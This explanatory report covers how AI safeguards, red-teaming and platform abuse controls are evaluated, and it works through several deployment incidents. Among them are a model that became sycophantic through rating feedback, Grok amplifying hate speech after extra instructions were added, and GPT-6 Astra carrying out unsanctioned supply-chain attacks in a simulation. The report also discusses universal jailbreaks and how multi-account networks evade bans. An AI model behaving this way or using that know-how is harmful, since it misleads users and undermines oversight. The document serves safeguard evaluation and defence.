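But the A/B test partly relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A model that has learned to please people will tend to get good ratings, however many users are in the test.

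The launch decision also failed, because OpenAI had a warning and gave it too little weight. No benchmark score would reveal this. An assessor would have needed the testers' comments and a record of how managers dealt with them. OpenAI promised to improve its model evaluation by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to change how it makes launch decisions, so that qualitative evidence of problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the metrics look good. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, but a company has little reason to invent a story in which it overrode its own experts.

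### Grok's extra instructions

On 8 July 2025 Grok published antisemitic posts on X. Some praised Adolf Hitler in reply to posts about floods in Texas, according to the AI Incident Database. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had changed code upstream of the bot. The update added deprecated instructions to those Grok was following. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

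xAI ran experiments to find out which of the old instructions were responsible. The company's findings, which Willison (2025) reproduced, blamed lines telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of a post, and to reply like a human. In a thread that already contained hate speech, reflecting the tone meant adding more of it.

Others gave different explanations. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and thought Grok's training had probably contributed too. These explanations can all be partly true, since bad instructions do the most damage in a model that readily follows them. Only xAI could run the experiments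 needed to test these explanations, and it had an interest in clearing its model of blame.

If xAI's account is right, the failure was in the deployed system's settings and the process for approving changes to them. An ordinary model evaluation in June would have tested Grok without the extra lines. A more demanding evaluation could have given the model provocative instructions and might have shown that one bad line was enough to cause trouble, but it could not have shown that a code update was about to add one. To catch that, xAI needed to repeat its tests whenever the surrounding code changed, or compare the instructions reaching the live bot with the approved version. The company had published Grok's system prompt after the incident in May, but a public prompt is of limited use if other code can add to it.

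### Eleven months without a filter

In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reported this from the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so suspicious conversations never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

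Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and the remaining 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. That is plausible, but staff read so few conversations that it depends heavily on Claude Sonnet 5 having flagged the right ones.

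No evaluation of the model's abilities would have exposed the gap. Anthropic already treated these models as potentially dangerous, which is why it had built the classifiers, and the classifiers could have passed a test on the public product. But the company lacked a complete list of the places where its models were running. Its previous risk report, in February, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since corrected that report's rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade". A much simpler test, using a contractor's account to send a message that the classifier should block, might have found the problem months earlier.

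An outside tip in April 2026 revealed another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any model weights. But the company said that discovering the eleven-month gap had made it think there were more likely to be similar problems it didn't know about.

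## Testing the safeguards around a model

One test message can reveal that a filter is switched off, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Judging a running filter takes longer. The filter will stop most people, so an assessor has to find out who gets past it, how much work that takes, and how often it hinders people who mean no harm.

### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

In February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out a procedure for evaluating safeguards in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The paper covers technical measures against misuse but not protection against theft of model weights. It draws on the institute's own tests of commercial models.

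The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve. Usage policies mostly list what users must not do, so AISI suggests rewriting each ban as a requirement. For example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer should also state its threat model and any assumptions.

Vague thresholds are a problem here too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Anthropic's policy at 10% for numerical safeguard targets because the policy mentioned a high catch rate without giving a figure.

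Next, the developer lists its safeguards, which AISI sorts into three kinds. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, stop users from getting harmful help from the model. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, stop people who might misuse the model from using it. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective, for example by finding new jailbreaks and updating the filters.

Evaluators need to know which safeguards exist, even if developers withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers, because otherwise they can't notice when a test skips one. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier comparison of four companies' protections against biological misuse, found reasonable outlines from OpenAI and Anthropic and almost no information from Google DeepMind. xAI said it had "deployed filters" without explaining what that meant.

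The third step is to gather evidence. A developer can hire people to attack the whole set of safeguards or one component, run a fixed collection of harmful prompts, or have another AI system search for weaknesses. Fixed prompts become less informative once developers have patched against them, whereas human attackers can find new problems. AISI wants third parties either to gather some of the evidence or to review what the developer has gathered.

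In the fourth step, the developer plans how to test the safeguards again after release, since new jailbreaks keep appearing. Finally, the developer explains in writing why the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. AISI recommends having outsiders criticise this justification and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

The steps do not include a pass mark, and the science was probably too immature to set one. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry list of safeguards, did not recommend a combination of them because measuring their resilience was still "an active research area".

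### Measuring red-team effort

Suppose a red team needs forty hours to get past a set of safeguards. Whether that is enough depends on who is likely to attack and how long they would keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025) works through an answer for an imaginary developer. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as a continuation of the institute's work on the principles.

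The imaginary developer's model can already help with a dangerous project, so the developer cannot argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability. The threat is a novice, meaning someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route.

Experts on that route write a set of requests covering the help a novice would want along the way. The red team then tries to get answers from the protected assistant. They can word the requests as they like, take them in any order, and piece an answer together from several conversations. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

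For each member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against time spent. One person's line might rise by an answer or two a week, while another's might stay flat for eight days and then rise sharply because that person has found a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that makes the assistant answer almost anything as if it had no safeguards. A single success rate would not show this difference. The developer combines the lines into one estimate and extends it beyond the period tested.

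Account bans would make this measurement erratic, because red-teamers would spend their time opening new accounts. So in the main test they keep their accounts, and the developer adds time to their score each time the platform would have banned them. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to regain access despite the identity checks. Experts then adjust for illegal tactics that testers can't use.

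The hypothetical developer in the test updates its safeguards every 24 hours, but a red-teamer with a new jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon. A real novice would take longer because they would have laboratory work or coding to do between questions. The test therefore also triggers an update after every three answered requests, assuming that a novice could not use more than three answers in a day.

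All this assumes the red team is trying hard. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying contractors a bonus for success, dropping those who do much worse than the rest, and not hiring anyone who owns shares in the developer, since shareholders gain from a release. The team should have at least as much money, access and information as the novice would.

### From effort to a risk estimate

To turn red-team effort into risk, the developer estimates how much harm attackers would cause in a year:

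R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers persist before giving up, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who puts in time *t* succeeds. The integral averages that chance over all attackers, including those who give up early.

The developer uses the formula with different versions of *p*. Call the chance of success p₀ if the assistant does not exist, p₁ if it exists without safeguards, and p₂ if it has them. The corresponding risks are R₀, R₁ and R₂, and the added risk from releasing the protected assistant is

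U = R₂ − R₀

(The paper's printed formula for R₀ contains p₁, apparently by mistake.)

Experts estimate p₀ from how hard the project is without AI, and p₁ with the help of dangerous-capability tests. The red team's results then give p₂:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

*Q* is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day to an unprotected assistant, and *r* is the number answered so far. *E*(*r*) is the extra time an attacker needs to get those *r* answers past the safeguards, and it varies from person to person. According to the equation, an attacker using a protected assistant reaches the same chance of success as one using an unprotected assistant, but later.

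Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker makes three requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after getting 60 answers. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If the red team's results suggest that getting 60 answers past the safeguards takes 80 days longer, the attacker reaches the same 10% chance on day 100. If 50% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 100, the safeguards have cut the number who reach that 10% chance by 90%.

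The safeguards in this example work by making people give up, so the result depends heavily on *f*(*t*). Experts have to guess at it, because few people have ever tried to cause harm on this scale and fewer have recorded how long they persisted. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also list its assumptions, some of which they say are false but can be made conservative:

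- Causing the harm takes at least the two weeks that define an attempt.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Attackers ask a protected assistant for the same things, in the same order, as they would an unprotected one.
- They want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

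The second and third look the most fragile. A capable assistant may tempt people who would never have tried without it, which would make *a* larger with the assistant than without. Once somebody posts a jailbreak online, every attacker's odds improve together.

### Keeping the estimate current

The imaginary developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. After release, the red team keeps searching for months, online as well as in its own tests, and the developer feeds new results into the model. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

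Clymer and colleagues check whether a one-month response is quick enough by simulating the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. Attackers partway through an attempt keep their progress and speed up. With the example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a response within one month is soon enough. Both periods are illustrative, and the argument fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, which may well include some cyberattacks. The paper leaves fast threats as an open problem.

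The finished safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise risk above the threshold. Three claims support it: that the assistant could do so only by helping novices along the chosen route, that the safeguards and policies keep the risk from that route below the threshold, and that the safeguards stay in place. The second of these depends on further claims, including that the requests are representative, that the red team is better than the novices, and that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in the product.

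If any claim that an argument depends on is false, that undermines its conclusion. The eleven-month gap in safeguards on Anthropic's contractor platforms would have disproved the claim that safeguards stay in place, even if every red-team result had been perfect.

### Results with and without safeguards

Evaluators can measure what each safeguard contributes by giving the same tasks to the helpful-only model, the model with its refusals, and the full product with classifiers. If the scores are 80%, 30% and 2%, the refusals have removed 50 percentage points and the classifiers another 28.

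In September 2026, AISI, a government institute, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside a cybersecurity exercise it had been given (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Another AI system simulated the surroundings, so nothing real was at risk. AISI turned off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt when nothing blocked it, and found more unsanctioned attacks than with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This result shows the model's tendencies, but measuring what share of those attacks the classifiers would have stopped would require a second run with them on.

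Evaluators should also check the quality of a model's answers after a jailbreak, because a jailbreak can make the model less competent. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that companies report this along with how easily the safeguards fail. It also proposes separate results for each major version of a product, which would reduce the risk of portfolio blindness.

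### Harmful requests missed, harmless requests blocked

Even a classifier with low error rates can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

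| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Let through | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, because harmful requests are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless traffic produces far more false alarms than real ones. If staff spent five minutes on each alarm, they would need about 840 hours to find the 95 harmful requests that the classifier flagged, and they would not see the five it missed.

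One remedy is to run a slower, more careful check on whatever the first classifier flags. If the second check keeps 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers get about 90 real cases and 100 false ones. This assumes the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Looking at an account's whole history instead of one request can also help.

Blocking flagged requests instead of reviewing them saves staff time, but each false alarm then stops a legitimate request. If one request in a thousand is wrongly blocked overall, the rate will be higher for people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, because the false alarms will cluster among them. If biologists sent 50,000 of the 10 million requests and received half of the 10,000 false alarms, the classifier would be blocking a tenth of their requests.

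SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a trade-off between safety and utility, for example because methods for making vaccines can also help produce dangerous viruses. GovAI similarly wants companies to publish false-alarm rates on harmless prompts, with results for each category of biological risk. Without these figures, a company could improve the share of harmful prompts it catches by blocking more prompts of every kind.

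### Time to repair

No safeguard lasts indefinitely, so the time between discovery and repair is also worth measuring. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is a public example. Three days after the release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let it search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company couldn't separate citizens from non-citizens, so it disabled Fable 5 for everybody. The model returned on 1 July.

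The 19-day suspension included negotiations with the government, so its length does not show how fast engineers could write a fix. It also excludes the time when the jailbreak worked but nobody had reported it. An assessor would want separate dates for when the weakness appeared, when someone found it, when the company cut off access, and when a retest confirmed the repair.

Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". Interpreting that figure would require knowing how many cases there were, how much they varied, and how many harmless requests the classifier now stops.

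Anthropic and the government also disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it narrow and said it gave no more help than other public models would. Afterwards Anthropic published a list of the harms its cyber classifiers are and are not meant to prevent, which is the sort of statement AISI asks for in its first step. Anthropic also drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, intended to give companies and governments a common basis for discussing their severity, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

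### Comparing four companies in July 2026

A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, covers automated evaluations but excludes safeguard testing. The non-profit FAR.AI produced the largest public comparison that month.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 on 360 harmful requests, split evenly among biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They prepared 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

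Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each field and kept it only if it worked on at least half. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half. Finally, they ran the attacks that were left on all 72 requests in the field and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%.

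| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. For the two models that withstood the attacks, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking Grok's safeguards in cyber, its weakest field, cost only $24. Expert-chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly or worse in the other four fields.

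An AI grader decided which attacks had worked, and the researchers checked it against people's judgements of 600 responses. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. Hundreds of attacks still reached the pass mark, so the misses evidently weren't spread evenly. If they had been, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would have scored about 73% and fallen short. Even so, the counts for the weaker models are probably too low, and a zero for a stronger model is a little less certain than it looks. The grader also did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the test measures compliance more than help to an attacker.

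The differences between models are far too large for grading errors to explain, but the test leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. The attack success rate was higher in conversations for Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16%, up from 2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (24.68%, up from 2.74%). Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than with single prompts. Turning on one Grok model's reasoning mode cut the success rate in conversations by almost 45 percentage points.

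### What a failed attack proves

Sceptics object that when a red team finds nothing, the result is better evidence of the team's limits than of the safeguards' strength. Fable 5, for example, passed whatever tests Anthropic ran before release, but another company found a jailbreak within days.

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 attack prompts independently and at random from a large collection, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no attack succeeds, three divided by the number of trials approximates this upper limit.

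The bound applies to prompts from that collection. Real collections often contain many variations on a few templates, which tend to fail or succeed together, so the evaluator learns less than the number of prompts suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction. With groups of 25 similar prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises to over 3%.

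A 1% attack success rate may also not be reassuring if attackers can keep trying. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound doesn't hold for an attacker who adapts. They learn from each refusal and choose the next prompt accordingly, so the average over a random collection of prompts doesn't describe their chances. Skilled selection can make a large difference even without adapting to the answers. In FAR.AI's tests on Gemini, 46% of the attacks the expert chose were universal jailbreaks, against only 1.8% of the random ones. FAR.AI estimated that its techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 random attacks had been a simple random sample of these, finding no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 would still be consistent with about 300,000 of the combinations working.

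Kaur accepts much of this criticism but rejects the conclusion that clean results are worthless. Evaluators can learn a lot from a failed attack if they know how often the same team succeeds against weak safeguards and against strong ones. Suppose a team breaks weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, and the evaluator initially thinks the safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong. If the team fails, the chance that the safeguards are weak drops from 50% to 10%. If the team instead breaks strong safeguards 85% of the time, its failure lowers the chance only to 40%.

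Evaluators therefore have to test the team as well as the safeguards. They could give the team a system with a known weakness, without disclosing the weakness, and measure how often the team gets through. Kaur calls this a positive control and says that almost no laboratory reports the resulting success rate. The team's success rate against good safeguards is harder to estimate, because someone first has to establish that the safeguards are good. An outside team's failure is even harder to interpret when its access is as short as Charnock and colleagues describe, because the team may have run out of time.

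Kaur also warns against counting every prompt from an adaptive team as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one campaign. A second trial requires different people to start again without seeing the first team's notes.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report, come closer to this because many people search separately and earn money only if they succeed. But the number who sign up overstates the number of serious campaigns. Some participants give up after an hour, and a few may prefer to sell or use what they find.

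Anthropic reported in 2025 that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. That version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When the company put a later version online for a week that February, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic now takes reports on Fable 5 through the bounty platform HackerOne, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

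## Testing platform-level controls, security and internal use

Someone who finds a jailbreak still needs an account to use it, and the platform can close that account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). To judge whether that is a good result, an assessor would need to know how many abusive accounts stayed open, how long the banned ones had been active, and how many belonged to innocent people.

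### How platforms link and judge accounts

A platform collects signals about each account from what the user types, from metadata (information that accompanies a request, such as its time and network address) and from the account's payment card. A program combines these signals into a score.

Suppose a simple scoring rule starts with odds of 1 to 999 that a new account belongs to an abuse network, because one in 1,000 does. Network accounts are 50 times as likely as ordinary ones to share a payment card with a banned account, and 20 times as likely to send prompts built on a known template. If the two signals are independent, an account that shows both has odds of 1,000 to 999, or roughly an even chance, of belonging to a network.

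That justifies a closer look but not a ban. A human reviewer might find that the accounts belong to classmates whose college pays for everyone with one card and whose teacher handed out the prompt. In that case the signals were not independent, and the score was too high. If the review supports the suspicion, the reviewer can warn the user, limit or close the account, or tell the police. A banned user can appeal, and ideally someone else reviews the case.

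Appeals reveal some mistaken bans. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). A year later the figures were 1.45 million, 52,000 and 1,700, as quoted in *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. In each period, little more than 0.1% of bans were overturned. The true error rate is probably higher, because some wrongly banned users give up or open another account instead of appealing. An assessor could estimate it by re-judging a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

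Ban totals are hard to compare over time. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, so the total rose more than sixteenfold in a year. Abuse may have grown, or detection may have improved. Anthropic also changed its stated grounds for a ban. In 2025 it mentioned only breaches of its usage policy, but by 2026 it had added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves.

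### Misuse that one conversation does not reveal

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes in unusual detail a case of abuse spread over many accounts. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of distilling its Claude models without permission. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or fewer than 700 per account on average.

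Many of the prompts looked harmless. In one example from Anthropic, the prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which an honest customer might want. Such a prompt became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise.

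Bans had limited effect because commercial resellers ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts open at once, and its operators mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic made these attributions itself and has a commercial interest in the subject, although it reports that industry partners saw some of the same actors on their platforms.

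A tester who sent the data-analyst prompt from a single account would get a helpful answer, which is the correct response to that prompt. To test whether the platform detects a network of accounts, the tester would have to build one.

### Tests from ordinary accounts

The test accounts have to look like any others. If a company knows which accounts belong to assessors, its staff may review them more carefully, or its software may exempt them from bans. Assessors therefore sign up as ordinary customers and don't tell the abuse team.

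Assessors also need a job that looks harmful but isn't. They could write a small software library that nobody uses, then ask for help exploiting a flaw in it. They could run 30 networks of six accounts each and divide the job among the accounts in each network. In ten networks, the accounts would share a payment card and a network address. In another ten, they would share only their working hours, and in the last ten, nothing except the job. If the platform banned nine networks in the first set, four in the second and one in the third, it would evidently depend on billing and network data, and a criminal who kept cards and addresses separate could avoid detection. Another 30 groups of accounts should do ordinary office work using shared cards, to show how often the platform bans innocent colleagues.

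The average time a platform takes to ban abusive networks can be misleading if it leaves out the networks the platform missed. Suppose assessors run ten networks for 30 days. The platform bans four of them, after one, two, three and four days, and doesn't detect the other six. The average delay for the banned networks is two and a half days, but the median delay for all ten is more than 30 days because most of them survived the whole test. A company's own statistics are prone to the same error because it can only measure delays for the cases it caught.

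Testing platform-level controls can break a platform's terms of use, which may forbid false names, multiple accounts or requests for exploits. The company could ban the researchers' other accounts or sue them, and some tests might break computer misuse laws. A safe harbour is a law or a promise that protects people who do this research in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and AI companies to create targeted safe harbours for auditors who follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability.

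A safe harbour that exempted the test accounts from bans would ruin the test. A company can instead promise not to sue, let its abuse team ban any account it finds, and restore the researchers' own accounts afterwards. A third party could hold a sealed list of the test accounts, so that researchers can prove which activity was theirs and a criminal can't later pose as one of them.

### What to look for in the records

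With test accounts, assessors can only reproduce attacks they have thought of. The platform's logs show real attacks but also contain private conversations, so assessors would normally read redacted records on the company's premises.

Assessors should draw separate samples of accounts that the company banned, accounts that it flagged and then cleared, and accounts that it never flagged. They can re-judge the first two samples without seeing the company's decisions, then compare the results with those decisions. For each account they consider abusive, they should search its history for the first abusive request. Companies may prefer to measure response time from the first alert, but this leaves out the time before anyone noticed the abuse.

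Abuse is harder to find among unflagged accounts. If one in 10,000 is abusive, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Assessors will find more abusive accounts by picking those that scored just below the alert threshold or that have links to banned ones. However, they can't use the results to estimate how common abuse is across the whole platform, because they chose suspicious accounts.

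Assessors also have to check that the company is serving the model they tested, since models and settings change. They can send the same prompts through ordinary accounts every week and compare the spread of answers. A clear shift shows that something has changed, but an unchanged spread is weaker evidence that nothing has, because a new version might differ only on rare requests. With inside access, assessors can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Changing one number in the weights changes their hash, but filters and system prompts need separate hashes.

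Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated checks on things that change quickly, such as API behaviour and settings, and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

### Was the control well designed, and did it operate all year?

Auditors of financial and security controls ask both questions. For example, a rule might require two people to review every high-scoring alert within a day. To judge the design, an auditor assumes that everyone follows the rule and asks whether it would stop the abuse. The threshold for a high score may be set too high, or a day may be too long.

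To check whether staff follow the rule, the auditor samples alerts from across the year and looks for two names and a timestamp on each. A small sample can miss violations. A random sample of 25 would include no violations about 7% of the time if staff broke the rule on 10% of alerts, and about 60% of the time if they broke it on 2%.

The sample also has to come from a complete list of the places where the company's models run. During the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, conversations on those platforms never reached the company's alert queue, so an auditor who checked every alert in it would have found nothing wrong. The auditor needs the list before sampling, preferably built from computing and billing records rather than from the abuse team's list.

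The European Union's Digital Services Act is a precedent for auditing platforms in this way. Online platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover duties such as acting on reports of illegal content, explaining removals to users, handling complaints, and assessing the platform's risks to society. The auditors judge compliance as positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the overall opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditors' recommendations or why it won't.

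Most of the first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors gave several large platforms negative opinions, even though they found that the platforms met many of the individual duties. Some auditors declined to reach conclusions on matters the Commission was already investigating, so their reports left open questions that readers might most have wanted answered.

These audits show that outsiders can examine moderation systems at very large companies and publish unfavourable results. They also have weaknesses that AI audits could inherit. The company chooses and pays its auditor. Some legal duties are vague, so an auditor may measure a company against its own interpretation of them. And a platform can follow a complaints procedure perfectly while its detection misses most abuse.

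### Threat reports describe what companies caught

AI companies publish accounts of abuse they have stopped. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest known article dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The campaign therefore ran for about 15 months, though these dates don't show when the operators started using ChatGPT.

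OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to make campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators had typed a description of their own work into ChatGPT, which must have helped the investigators considerably. A group that used ChatGPT only to polish its Spanish would have left much less evidence.

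Investigations also tend to follow leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts uncovered a much larger operation built around a fake expert institute. Published cases therefore over-represent abuse that leaves a trail. They are good evidence that a company can catch some serious operations, but they don't show what share it catches. A company that publishes more cases than its rivals may have better investigators or more abuse on its platform. For each case, an assessor can ask what first raised suspicion and how long the accounts had been active.

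### Estimating how much a platform missed

When a platform has two ways of finding abuse, assessors can estimate the total amount with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two channels for finding abuse, the company's own detection systems and user reports.

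Suppose that in one month automated detection finds 60 abusive accounts and user reports lead to 40, with 20 accounts on both lists. Automated detection found 20 of the 40 accounts that users reported, or half. If it finds half of all abusive accounts, its 60 must be half of the total:

N = (60 × 40) / 20 = 120

The two channels together found 80 different accounts (60 + 40 − 20), so both missed about 40. Even if all the assumptions hold, the estimated total has a 95% range of roughly 90 to 146 from chance alone.

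The most doubtful assumption is that the channels are independent. If both respond to the same signals, such as crude wording or a burst of activity, they will find the same careless users and miss the same careful ones. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. In the following invented case, the platform has 200 abusive accounts, and half of them belong to careful users.

| | Abusive accounts | Found by detection | Found by user reports | Found by both |
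|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless users | 100 | 55 | 35 | about 19 |
| Careful users | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 40 | about 20 |

The assessor gets the same three numbers as before and again estimates 120 accounts, but now the platform has missed 120 rather than 40.

The estimate can also be too high. If automated detection bans accounts within minutes, users cannot report them first, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Assessors can reduce this problem by running one channel silently for a while and recording what it would have banned. They should also look for a channel that depends on different signals, such as tips from other AI companies. Where the channels probably overlap too much, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

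### Protecting the weights

Anyone with ordinary access to a model can use distillation to copy some of its abilities, but stealing the weights gives a thief the model itself, so assessors need to examine the company's security too.

In a penetration test, the company and the testers first agree on a goal, a starting point and what is off limits. The testers may start outside the company, or with an ordinary employee's laptop to simulate an attacker who has already tricked somebody. For an AI company, a sensible goal is to copy a decoy file as large as the real weights without anyone noticing. The testers record each step and when, if ever, the security team responds.

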